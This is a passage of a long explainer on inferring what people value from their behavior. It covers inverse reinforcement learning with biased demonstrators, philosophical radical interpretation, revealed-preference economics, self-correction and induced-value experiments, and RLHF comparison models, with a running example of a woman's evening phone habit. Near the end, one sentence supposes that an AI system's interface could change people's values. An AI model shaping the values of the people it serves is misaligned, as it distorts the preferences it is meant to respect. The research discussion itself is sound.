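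A model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about what a person values. If someone spends 99 days on a dull task to reach a goal on day 100, a model that says they enjoy dull tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could score lower if it got a few details of the plan wrong. Steinhardt and Evans accept that looking closely at how the person does the dull work could help tell the two models apart, but they warn that in language modeling, simple models of word sequences had long out-predicted models based on grammatical structure.

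The natural fix is to include the biases in the model used to infer the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) models people who have false beliefs or whose priorities change as a temptation gets closer. Human participants who were shown the same choices also explained them by systematic departures from optimal behavior. This suggests that the models resemble the way people interpret each other, but it doesn't show that either the models or the participants were right about what anyone wanted.

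### Learning the biases from data

Researchers can't list every human bias in advance, so some have tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators that moved around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the demonstrators planned, then inferred the rewards from their behavior.

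Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They always assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. That isn't enough, since someone who always pursues the opposite of what they want is also consistent, so they tried two versions with a further assumption. In one, the researchers knew the true reward on some of the tasks and could learn the biases there. In the other, the network started out as an optimal planner and adjusted from there, so this version relies on people being fairly good at getting what they want.

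Each inferred reward's score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following it. The version with known rewards reached 90% on average, and the version with the optimal start reached 86%. The same network reached 80% under an assumption of Boltzmann rationality and 67% under an assumption of optimal behavior. Without the assumption behind the optimal start, the second version scored about zero on the same data, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

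Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimality scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. The exact planner also scored 96% with demonstrators who gave in to temptation, as long as their behavior wasn't noisy, but it averaged only 72% over all demonstrators. Shah and colleagues concluded that methods would need a middle ground between learning biases and assuming them.

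Their version with known rewards is the most attractive for use with real people, because in some settings the reward is fairly obvious. Rawat and Rust mention games in which a server gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, which makes it easier to infer what the server believes. But biases have to carry over from those settings to others, and a tennis player's misjudgments about serving may have little to do with how Mara spends her evenings.

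Several papers from 2026 replace the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal with weaker assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from several imperfect people. For each person, someone declares a limit on how far that person's behavior falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit, so adding a person can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it. If a limit is too low, the method can discard the true reward. Nobody can fall short under a reward that values everything equally, so that reward always remains, and the method needs further rules to choose among those left.

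*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If researchers assume only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, they can eventually learn which option is best but can't guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better it is. If the person's choices approach the Boltzmann formula with a known β, simple averaging recovers the differences in reward too. Both results require the person's mistakes to fade with experience, and Mara's habit might not.

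Lasting mistakes are harder to handle. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its guarantees still hold when the demonstrator is slightly wrong about the objective, but with an added error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding from work on social preferences in economic games that a choice can reveal the values behind it in fine detail. This is compatible with the theorem, because recovering values from choices works well when the model of how values lead to choices is right. Such a model is easier to get right in games with known payoffs.

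### How do people manage it?

People constantly infer each other's aims and often agree. If a man runs after a bus and swears as it pulls away, observers will think he wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions, including some about which rewards are likely.

Some normative assumptions are easy to accept. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the interpretation in which Mara chooses wrongly every evening. But many other pairs of values and biases remain, including one in which her bedtime is a goal and her scrolling a habit, and another in which the reverse is true. Excluding each pair takes a further assumption, and someone who excludes them all may have specified most of the answer by hand.

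Philosophers have studied a more ambitious version of this problem, called "radical interpretation". In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe an ideal interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman named Karla and must work out what she believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought the interpreter could do this by using principles of charity. Davidson's interpreter assumes that Karla is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. Lewis's interpreter assumes that she believes and wants roughly what the interpreter would in her place, and that her beliefs and desires make sense of what she does.

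Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that three people with different beliefs and desires could all interpret Karla charitably and reach three different answers. Davidson and Lewis hoped that decision theory would narrow down the possible answers. If Karla's preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, the interpreter can use a theorem to deduce degrees of belief and desire that would account for them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that every existing version of this approach either allows several interpretations, fails to apply to ordinary people or needs information that the interpreter can't have. The failure to apply to ordinary people is especially serious for inferring values, because the researcher is trying to understand Mara's inconsistencies, and a method that works only on consistent people can't help with that.

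In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also came to think that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as though Karl, his example, might be the only one of his kind. This suggests a better defense of shared assumptions. People have similar brains and needs, so what would explain your own behavior is decent evidence about what explains your neighbor's. This reasoning probably works well for explaining why someone runs after a bus. It works less well where people's assumptions differ, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behavior differently. Mara's friends might likewise disagree about whether an evening of scrolling is a pleasure or a lapse.

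### Looking inside the planner

The theorem concerns behavior, so looking at how a person reaches a decision might offer a way around it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her very strong hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and is relying on the odds, which make it unlikely that Bob has those cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and is relying on his confidence, which suggests that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

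If Alice were a computer program, we could settle the question by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was low. But this works only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Brain activity has no such labels, so a researcher has to decide what each pattern represents, which also requires interpretation.

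Reaction times raise the same difficulty. If Mara opens the app within half a second of sitting down, she might be acting out of habit, or the decision might be easy, since people tend to choose quickly when they much prefer one option. Such evidence can still be very useful. If the same brain activity accompanied Mara's scrolling and dozens of actions that everyone agrees are habits, that would be a good reason to call her scrolling a habit. But that conclusion would depend on the agreement about the other actions, and concluding that she doesn't value scrolling would require a further assumption that people don't value what they do out of habit. Similarly, in radical interpretation, Karla's interpreter already knows everything about her brain and still needs the principles of charity.

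### Rational people who are unsure of their values

Removing every bias wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Suppose Nadia and Omar are perfectly rational and both give to charity. Nadia thinks there is a 30% chance that a chicken's suffering matters as much as a person's and a 70% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Omar is certain that it matters 30% as much. If Nadia maximizes expected value, she will give a chicken's suffering 30% of the weight of a person's, as Omar does, and they will make identical donations.

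The difference matters to anyone who wants to help them. If a program found a convincing argument that a chicken's suffering matters fully, Nadia would want it to act on that argument. Omar isn't uncertain about how much chickens matter, so he would want the program to keep weighing them at 0.3. Their donations don't show which response each of them would want.

This problem is less severe than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Nadia and Omar would behave differently once either could learn something relevant. Nadia would read books about animal minds to try to settle the question, while Omar would have no reason to. A program that can talk to them could also present the argument and check who changes their donations. But most people aren't perfectly rational about moral uncertainty, so when someone changes their donations after hearing an argument, the program still has to determine whether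 they learned something or were just talked into it.

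## Can people's own corrections show which choices were mistakes?

One way to find out whether people learned something or were just talked into it is to show them their earlier choices and ask which ones they stand by. Their answers are also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. But corrections might let researchers assume only that some of a person's choices count for more than others, instead of having to describe every bias.

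### Deciding which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, worked out what follows from an assumption of this kind. They describe a choice situation as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting, such as the order of the options, that may affect what someone picks but shouldn't matter to anyone judging the result. A researcher decides which situations to admit as evidence. Option x then ranks above option y if the person never picks y in an admitted situation where x is available.

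Suppose a student has both median valuations from the mug experiment, $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. If both situations count, the mug ranks above $2 and below $10. But the mug and $5 have no ranking, because the student would take the $5 as a chooser and keep the mug as a seller.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that such a ranking contains no cycles, as long as the admitted situations cover every finite set of options. They also prove that if someone picks an option in an admitted situation, nothing else that was available ranks above it. Any other criterion with this property can rank only pairs that theirs already ranks.

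Because of the same property, a researcher can't use the framework to call any choice it admits a mistake. The researcher first has to exclude the situation in which the person made the choice. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor but takes nothing when there are thirty. If both situations count, neither strawberry nor nothing ranks above the other. Excluding situations can only add pairs to the ranking, since it leaves fewer chances for choices to conflict. Strawberry ranks higher if the researcher excludes the large display because it overwhelms people. But excluding the small displays would rank taking nothing higher, and the shopper's choices can't settle which displays to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel want researchers to state such judgments openly and justify them by objective criteria where they can.

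### People who choose the same way in every setting

Researchers often see each person in only one situation, so they can't check whether that person would choose the same way in another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what researchers can still learn about a group. In their example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data, and 40% give permission when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

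Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and no one rejects an option because it is the default. The 40% who opt in would also have shared their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opt out would also have refused under the opt-in policy. So 75% of customers would choose the same way under both policies, and 40/75 of them, about 53%, favor sharing.

The other 25% accept whatever the default is, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The share of all customers who favor sharing could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 65%. Extending the 53% to everyone assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to how easily a default sways them, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. They expect this assumption to fail in many cases. For example, people who want privacy may care more about the decision than people who are happy to share, and so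 be more willing to change a default.

Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by comparing people with similar education or experience. They can also vary only how easily people are swayed, perhaps by having some memorize a ten-digit number before choosing. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for enrolling, so simply extending the result to everyone would have been misleading.

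Even the 53% depends on assuming that people who choose the same way under both defaults are choosing what they prefer. A bias that affects choices under both defaults would make this assumption false. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who put too much weight on the present and turn down a larger, later payment whichever option is the default. Mara's habit might work the same way. If she scrolls whether her phone opens on the video app or on a novel, the method will classify her as preferring videos.

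### Letting people correct themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people judge their own choices. Their main experiment covered six rules of rational choice and had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. One rule, transitivity, requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also choose A over C. Another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that someone who chooses A from A, B and C still choose A when C is unavailable.

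For each rule, participants decided whether to have lotteries chosen for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves, and their answers could affect their pay. They then made 33 lottery choices, including some where people often break the rules. Anyone who had broken a rule they had accepted saw the rule and the conflicting choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

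Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but accepting a rule didn't make them less likely to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example, and participants accepted these about 10% of the time. A shorter online experiment with 500 people tested the independence rule, under which a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when each is mixed with the same third lottery. The table shows what participants did about their conflicts. Its rows don't quite add up to 100% because a few participants did something else.

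| Rule accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of those rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards, because participants knew more when they revised their choices than when they first made them. The 37% are harder to interpret. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. Many participants may therefore just have been tired.

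The laboratory results are fairly good evidence that people don't revise their choices merely to look consistent or please the experimenter. Participants could also restore consistency by dropping the rule, and nothing on the screen favored either solution. Anyone who was merely obedient should also have followed the opposite rules. People who accept an absurd rule may be unusual, but participants who had accepted both a rule and its opposite also favored the standard rule, changing their choices in 40% of conflicts with it and 19% of conflicts with the opposite one. Nielsen and Rehbeck also point to a 1974 experiment in which few people revised their choices even after reading arguments for doing so.

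The online results are more troubling, since participants changed their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite. Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. We wouldn't expect this pattern if people revised mostly because they understood the rule better, although Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret.

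Two papers from early 2026 tested the result further. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time, comparing how much participants revised their choices to fit each rule with how much they revised them to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of more revision toward the rule only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This doesn't show that people reject the other four rules. For one of them, the comparison relied on only seven conflicts with the opposite rule.

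Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect was real but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the averages were 71% and 17%. About half of the online participants had accepted the opposite rule, so many may not have been paying close attention.

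Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to remove possible pressure to follow the rules. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". Participants could reconsider all their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. The researchers also made the reasons for breaking a rule easier to see. In one pair of lotteries, the first gave a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second a 58% chance, while both gave a 20% chance of €30. The first is better by a standard rule called stochastic dominance. But the same random draw determined both payoffs, and one time in five the first lottery paid nothing while the second paid €30, so someone who hates regret might knowingly choose the second.

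Among 237 participants, about 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and declined to endorse it. The other 30% were mistakes. These percentages don't apply to choices in general, because the researchers picked lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. The original 47% doesn't either, because Nielsen and Rehbeck picked questions that would produce many violations. How often people see their violations as mistakes seems to depend a lot on the rule and on how researchers present it.

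A sincere correction is also limited evidence of what a person values, because most of these rules concern whether choices are consistent with each other, and several sets of choices can satisfy them. If Mara scrolls every evening out of habit, she breaks neither transitivity nor the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so she would have nothing to correct under this method.

### Using informed choices as a benchmark

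Another approach is to give people relevant information and see whether they choose differently. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) did this with energy-efficient light bulbs, which can save people money. Many people don't buy them, perhaps because they don't know or don't think about what a bulb costs to run. The paper reports two randomized experiments, one of which compared the same people's choices before and after they received information. *The Lightbulb Paradox*, a summary of the work by the research center J-PAL, gives the sample as 2,620 people.

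Suppose a shopper would pay $1 extra for an efficient bulb before learning the running costs and $3 extra afterward. If the informed choice is right, the shopper had undervalued the bulb by $2, and a $2 subsidy would lead to the same purchase as the information. A ban on ordinary bulbs would also take them away from people who still want them once they know the costs. Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that moderate subsidies may make people better off, but that poor information and inattention alone don't justify a ban.

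This approach assumes that informed people choose what is best for them. Goldin and Reck point out that in many applications, there is little reason to think that any observed setting leads everyone to do so. Informed shoppers may still give too much weight to the price they pay today, or overreact to a striking figure about energy costs. They may also have guessed which bulb the experimenter wanted them to choose.

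Defenders can reply that the benchmark doesn't have to be free of all bias. If it removes ignorance about running costs, it can show how much that ignorance matters, provided that researchers limit their conclusions to that effect. Researchers can check for pressure by giving a comparison group equally prominent information that has no bearing on which bulb is better. Repeating the choice weeks later would show whether people had briefly overreacted. Goldin and Reck suggest testing whether people put too much weight on the present by comparing choices with immediate payoffs to choices whose payoffs all come later.

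### Mara's Sunday and Monday

On Sunday afternoon, Mara sets a limit of 20 minutes a day on a video app. When the limit appears on Monday evening, she overrides it and scrolls until midnight. Bernheim and Rangel describe arguments for trusting either choice in this kind of reversal as the guide to what a person really values. Someone choosing in advance is less exposed to temptation, but may also overthink the decision and underrate a pleasure that isn't yet available. If both of Mara's choices count, neither option ranks above the other, and if one choice is excluded, the remaining choice decides the ranking. Goldin and Reck's method can't help, because it leaves open the preferences of inconsistent people like Mara.

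The limit still provides some evidence beyond her scrolling. People rarely restrict their own future choices unless they expect to choose something they would rather avoid. But Mara may have set the limit out of guilt, or because her sister kept asking her to. She also left herself an easy way around it, when she could have had a friend choose the passcode. If she wanted a reminder and not a barrier, the limit worked on Monday even though she overrode it.

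Mara may also have had a miserable Monday that she hadn't foreseen. Her two choices then don't necessarily conflict, because an evening of videos may be worth more to her after a bad day. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger similarly, as something that affects what an option is worth. An observer could ask Mara on Sunday whether the limit should apply even after a miserable day. If she says yes, a bad Monday no longer reconciles her two choices.

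The observer could also use the controls from the experiments. The observer could show Mara both choices, let her tighten the limit, remove it or leave it alone, and then apply her answer. They would need to do this on Monday evenings and Tuesday mornings as well as on Sundays, since asking only on Sundays would favor the limit. Asking about evenings when she kept to the limit would make the question sound less like a criticism. They could also offer her a pointless limit, such as a cap on reading, because if she accepts that too, her acceptance of the first limit is weak evidence of what she values.

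The observer would have a good case for treating Mara's overrides of Sunday's limit as mistakes if she still endorsed the limit on Monday evenings, with the app in front of her, and if the observer could identify something wrong with the overrides. For instance, she might press the button before she notices what she is doing, or wrongly believe that videos help her sleep. The observer would still be assuming that attentive, informed choices count for more, but Mara would agree with the conclusion when she was most tempted to reject it.

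If she instead defends the limit every Sunday and the override every Monday, knowing the same facts both days, the observer has no good reason to prefer either judgment. A program acting for her should then leave both the limit and her option to override it in place.

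## What do tests with a known true reward show?

Nobody can look up whether Mara really wants the limit on her phone. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this problem by giving people something new to value and telling them exactly what it is worth. This is called an induced value, and experimenters usually create it by paying participants for outcomes on a known scale. The economist Vernon Smith worked out the theory in papers from 1976 and 1982.

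Suppose a participant earns $5 for every red token she collects and $2 for every blue one. She probably didn't care about tokens before the experiment, so a red one should now be worth $3 more to her than a blue one, and the researcher knows this before she collects any. Simulated tests of reward recovery also start from a known reward, but a simulated demonstrator makes only the mistakes programmed into it, while a paid participant makes the mistakes a person would make.

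*ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes (Healy, 2026), explains Smith's conditions. People must always want more money, so that the action that pays most is also the one they value most. Payment must also depend on what people do, in a way they know and understand. A flat fee for showing up gives them no reason to prefer one action to another. The payment has to outweigh everything else they care about during the task, such as the effort of thinking, and experimenters can pay a small commission on each trade to offset that effort. Participants should also see only their own payoffs, so that generosity, envy and the wish to come first don't affect their decisions.

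Paying Mara $1 for each evening of reading wouldn't make reading worth $1 to her, because she already has feelings about books and her phone, and $1 may not outweigh them. Tokens and cards work better because few people care about them for their own sake. When payments depend on chance, a researcher can know every payment and still not know how a person values the gamble. For example, someone may prefer a sure $4 to a coin toss for $10, although the toss pays $5 on average.

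### A card worth two dollars

In 2014 the economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott published an experiment in which attitudes to risk shouldn't matter. They gave each participant a card redeemable for $2 and asked at what price the participant would sell it, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a common way to measure what something is worth to someone. The participant names an asking price, and then a random price is drawn between zero and a limit, which ranged from $4 to $8. If the random price is higher than the asking price, the participant sells the card at the random price. Otherwise the participant redeems it for $2.

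The asking price therefore decides whether the sale happens but not how much the seller gets. These are the earnings for three asking prices:

| Asking price | If the random price is $1.50 | If it is $2.50 | If it is $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| $2 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| $3 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 |

Asking for $2 is never worse than asking for any other amount, whatever price comes up, so anyone who wants money should ask for $2, however they feel about risk.

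The card was worth $2 in every version of the experiment, but only 41 of 245 participants, about 17%, asked for an amount within 5 cents of that, and 23% came within 50 cents. After feedback and repetition, 31% came within 5 cents. Those who missed tended to ask for too much, and asking prices changed with the highest possible random price.

Cason and Plott proposed that people mistook the procedure for a more familiar kind of sale, in which the seller receives the price they ask. This is the seller's version of a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask for $2, because selling at that price would gain them nothing. If all random prices are equally likely, they would expect to earn the most on average by asking for a price halfway between $2 and the limit, which is $3 when the limit is $4 and $5 when it is $8.

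A method that treats asking prices as true values would put this person's value for the card at $5. It would also pass a test on held-out choices, because the person would ask for $5 again. Lowering the limit to $4 would reveal a problem, because the inferred value would drop to $3. But $3 is also wrong, and we can tell only because we know the card's value.

The first-price misreading doesn't seem to explain all the errors. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, a discussion paper, replicates Cason and Plott's results and adds two tests that compare behavior in the procedure with behavior in a real first-price auction. The paper concludes from these tests that at least some participants must be misunderstanding the procedure in other ways.

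Even when researchers know the reward and can see the behavior, they may not know the planner that connects the two. Suppose someone asks for $3 when the card is worth $2 and the limit is $4. They may be adding a dollar to the card's value, adding half of its value, or splitting the difference between its value and the limit. The experimenter could tell these rules apart by using a $6 card with a limit of $10, for which they would give $7, $9 and $8. Nobody can run the same kind of test on Mara's love of reading, because nobody can set it to a new level and see how her behavior changes.

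Misunderstanding might also explain why sellers valued the coffee mugs so much more than choosers did. Economists in Zurich tested this with 139 people, about half buyers and half sellers. Everyone could trade a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs, and then a box of chocolates. Instead of naming a single price, participants decided whether to trade at each of 21 listed prices, and had to work out what each decision would leave them with. With the card, 71% made the choices that earned the most.

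Of the 139 participants, 81 passed every test of understanding. They traded the card at the right prices and calculated all their payoffs for both the card and the chocolates correctly on the first attempt. Yet the sellers among them valued the chocolates at an average of 7.65 francs, and the buyers at 4.63. People can therefore understand the procedure and still show this gap.

Passing a known-reward test also doesn't guarantee that a procedure will find a single value for something else. The procedure recovered the right value of the card from all 81 people, but then gave two very different values for the chocolates, depending on whether people were randomly assigned to buy or sell. Either the procedure is less accurate for chocolates than for cards, or the chocolates had no single value.

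### Teaching people a van's rewards

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the idea to learning from comparisons, which companies use to train chatbots. Participants recruited online learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. Other moves cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. The instructions described these amounts as the van's finances, so the experiment relied on participants adopting the van's profit as their own goal.

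After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips of the van. Knox and colleagues then removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, which most of Cason and Plott's participants apparently did not.

Most methods assume that people compare the clips' partial returns, meaning the total reward collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, which here means how far the driving in a clip falls short of the best possible driving. When nothing in the task depends on chance, it is:

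regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

V is the most that the van could still earn from a given square. In a simplified version of the task, every move costs $1, arriving earns $50, and the van starts five moves from its destination, so V(start) is 45. In one clip, the van makes two moves toward the destination. It loses $2 and reaches a square where V is 47, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0. In the other clip, it makes two moves away from the destination. It again loses $2 but reaches a square where V is 43, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 43) = 4.

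Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that people will choose between them at random. If people follow the Boltzmann formula with regret in place of reward and β at 1, they should pick the first clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested whether the partial-return model or the regret model describes people better. They gave both models the true reward, adjusting only its scale, and measured how well each predicted people's answers. Lower scores are better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. Very roughly, the partial-return model assigned a probability of 54% to the answer people chose, and the regret model assigned it 57%.

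The regret model is clearly better, but neither model predicted the answers much better than chance, even though both used the correct reward. Many of the clips may have been almost equally good, in which case nobody could have predicted the answers well. Still, a researcher who judged this reward only by its predictions might easily have rejected it in favor of a wrong one that fit better.

Knox and colleagues also inferred rewards from the preferences and worked out the best way to drive under each inferred reward. They scored that driving by the true reward, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model did so more often. Enough data therefore made up for a worse model of how people choose, at least in this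 task. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, and without them that model led to worse driving than random.

One reason for its trouble is that comparing partial returns can't reveal a constant added to every reward. Suppose each move earned $1 instead of costing $1. Two clips of the same length would gain the same amount, so people who compare partial returns would give the same answers as before. But the best plan would be to drive around forever and never deliver anything. Adding 100 to the value of both scrolling and reading was harmless in Mara's case because she picks one of them every evening regardless, but adding a constant stops being harmless when an action can end the task.

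Gambles cause a different problem. Suppose a safe road earns nothing, while a risky one has an even chance of losing $10 or winning some prize. People who compare what happened in each clip will rank winning above the safe road and the safe road above losing, whatever the prize is. But the risky road is better on average only if the prize is more than $10. If people answer without error, their answers will be the same for a $9 prize as for an $11 prize, so the answers can't show which road is better.

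Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model avoids both problems. If people's preferences follow regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward with the same best policies as the true one. That is a strong assumption, because it requires people to recognize good decisions. The researchers deliberately made the best route hard to find from most squares, and the regret model still did better.

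### Changing the answers without changing the reward

When a model of choice doesn't fit people, researchers usually look for a better model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers instead. They taught participants the rewards of a similar delivery task, then tried to get them to compare clips the way a particular learning method assumes.

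In one experiment, the researchers showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use it. In another, they trained participants to calculate one of these quantities and base their choices on it. They also tested whether this training carried over to a new game about a spaceship. In the last set of experiments, they changed only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to prompt choices based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to prompt choices based on regret.

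The table compares each group with its control group. The display experiment had about 40 people per group, and the other experiments had nine or ten.

| What changed | Intended basis for choices | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned rewards lead to better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on display | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Number on display | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
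| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Question wording | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Question wording | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

The third row is a counterexample to behavioral validation. Training made people's answers fit the assumed model much better, yet the rewards learned from those answers led to worse driving. Without the true reward, the better fit would have suggested that the training had helped. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial returns. The groups were small, and the researchers judged the driving results by eye, without a statistical test.

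Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where each path was likely to lead. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly shifted answers toward regret.

In all these experiments, people who had learned the same reward gave different answers depending on what they saw, practiced or read. If the researchers hadn't known the rewards, they could easily have concluded that the groups valued different things. Because they had taught everyone the same reward, they could attribute the differences to how people expressed it. With people's own values, they would also have to ask whether the interface had changed those values, as an AI system might.

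### People who act on a known reward

Comparing clips is quite different from playing a game or managing one's life. The obvious test of IRL would be to pay people according to a written reward, record what they do, infer a reward from the record and compare it with the written one. Such tests seem to be rare.

Kim and colleagues had much of what they needed to test an inferred reward against a known one. Their street-crossing game scored people by a fixed rule that rewarded progress and early finishes and penalized collisions by severity. The highway game awarded points at a rate that grew with the square of the car's speed. They compared inferred planning depth with questionnaire measures of anxiety and impulsivity, but their main results don't compare the inferred reward with the scoring rule. A mismatch would also have been hard to interpret, since some players may have disliked crashing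 more than the rule penalized it.

*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested an inferred reward more indirectly. The researchers inferred a reward from an expert at a game and used it to give other players feedback, which produced a statistically significant improvement in their expected performance. The inferred reward must have contained something useful about the game, but it may not have matched the game's actual goal, because feedback that pushed beginners toward the expert's habits could also have helped them.

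In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues found in two experiments that people systematically changed how they performed a task when they were teaching it, and that standard IRL methods learned better from them than from people who were just doing the task. Tests with people who are teaching may therefore overestimate how well a method would do with Mara, who isn't trying to teach anyone when she opens the app.

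A method could allow for teaching, but it might misjudge who is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when a person and a robot want the same outcome, it is safer for the robot to assume that the person is simply doing the task. Their experiments with human data supported this. A robot that doesn't know whether a person is teaching can use this result to choose which mistake to risk, but it may still infer the wrong reward.

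### From assigned rewards to people's own values

Suppose one method can recover any value people hold, and another works only on simple rewards people have just learned. Both would pass the tests in this section, so a pass doesn't show which kind a method is. A failure would show that a method isn't the first kind, since a method that can recover any value should recover the value of a $2 card.

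A method can fail a test for reasons that aren't its fault. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that an experiment never tests a theory alone. It also tests side assumptions, for example that the payments were large enough and the instructions clear. Confusing instructions can excuse the failure of a theory about how people behave when they understand their choices. They are a weaker excuse for a method that infers values, because real people are often confused and the method has to infer their values anyway.

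Low payments are a better excuse. When the limit is $4, asking for $3 instead of $2 costs an average of 12.5 cents. Someone might give that up to avoid thinking about the problem, or for the fun of holding out for a high price. The person would then care about more than the $2, and the researcher wouldn't know the true reward.

The conditions that make the reward known also make it hard to extend a pass to Mara. Payment has to outweigh other motives, so nobody is torn between two things they care about. Participants see only their own payoffs, so nobody takes the small apple out of politeness. They learn the reward in a few minutes, can usually say what it is, and haven't had years to form habits around it. Knox and colleagues also knew which features mattered, such as coins and sheep, and had to infer only how much each one counted, but nobody has a list of the features that matter in Mara's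 evenings.

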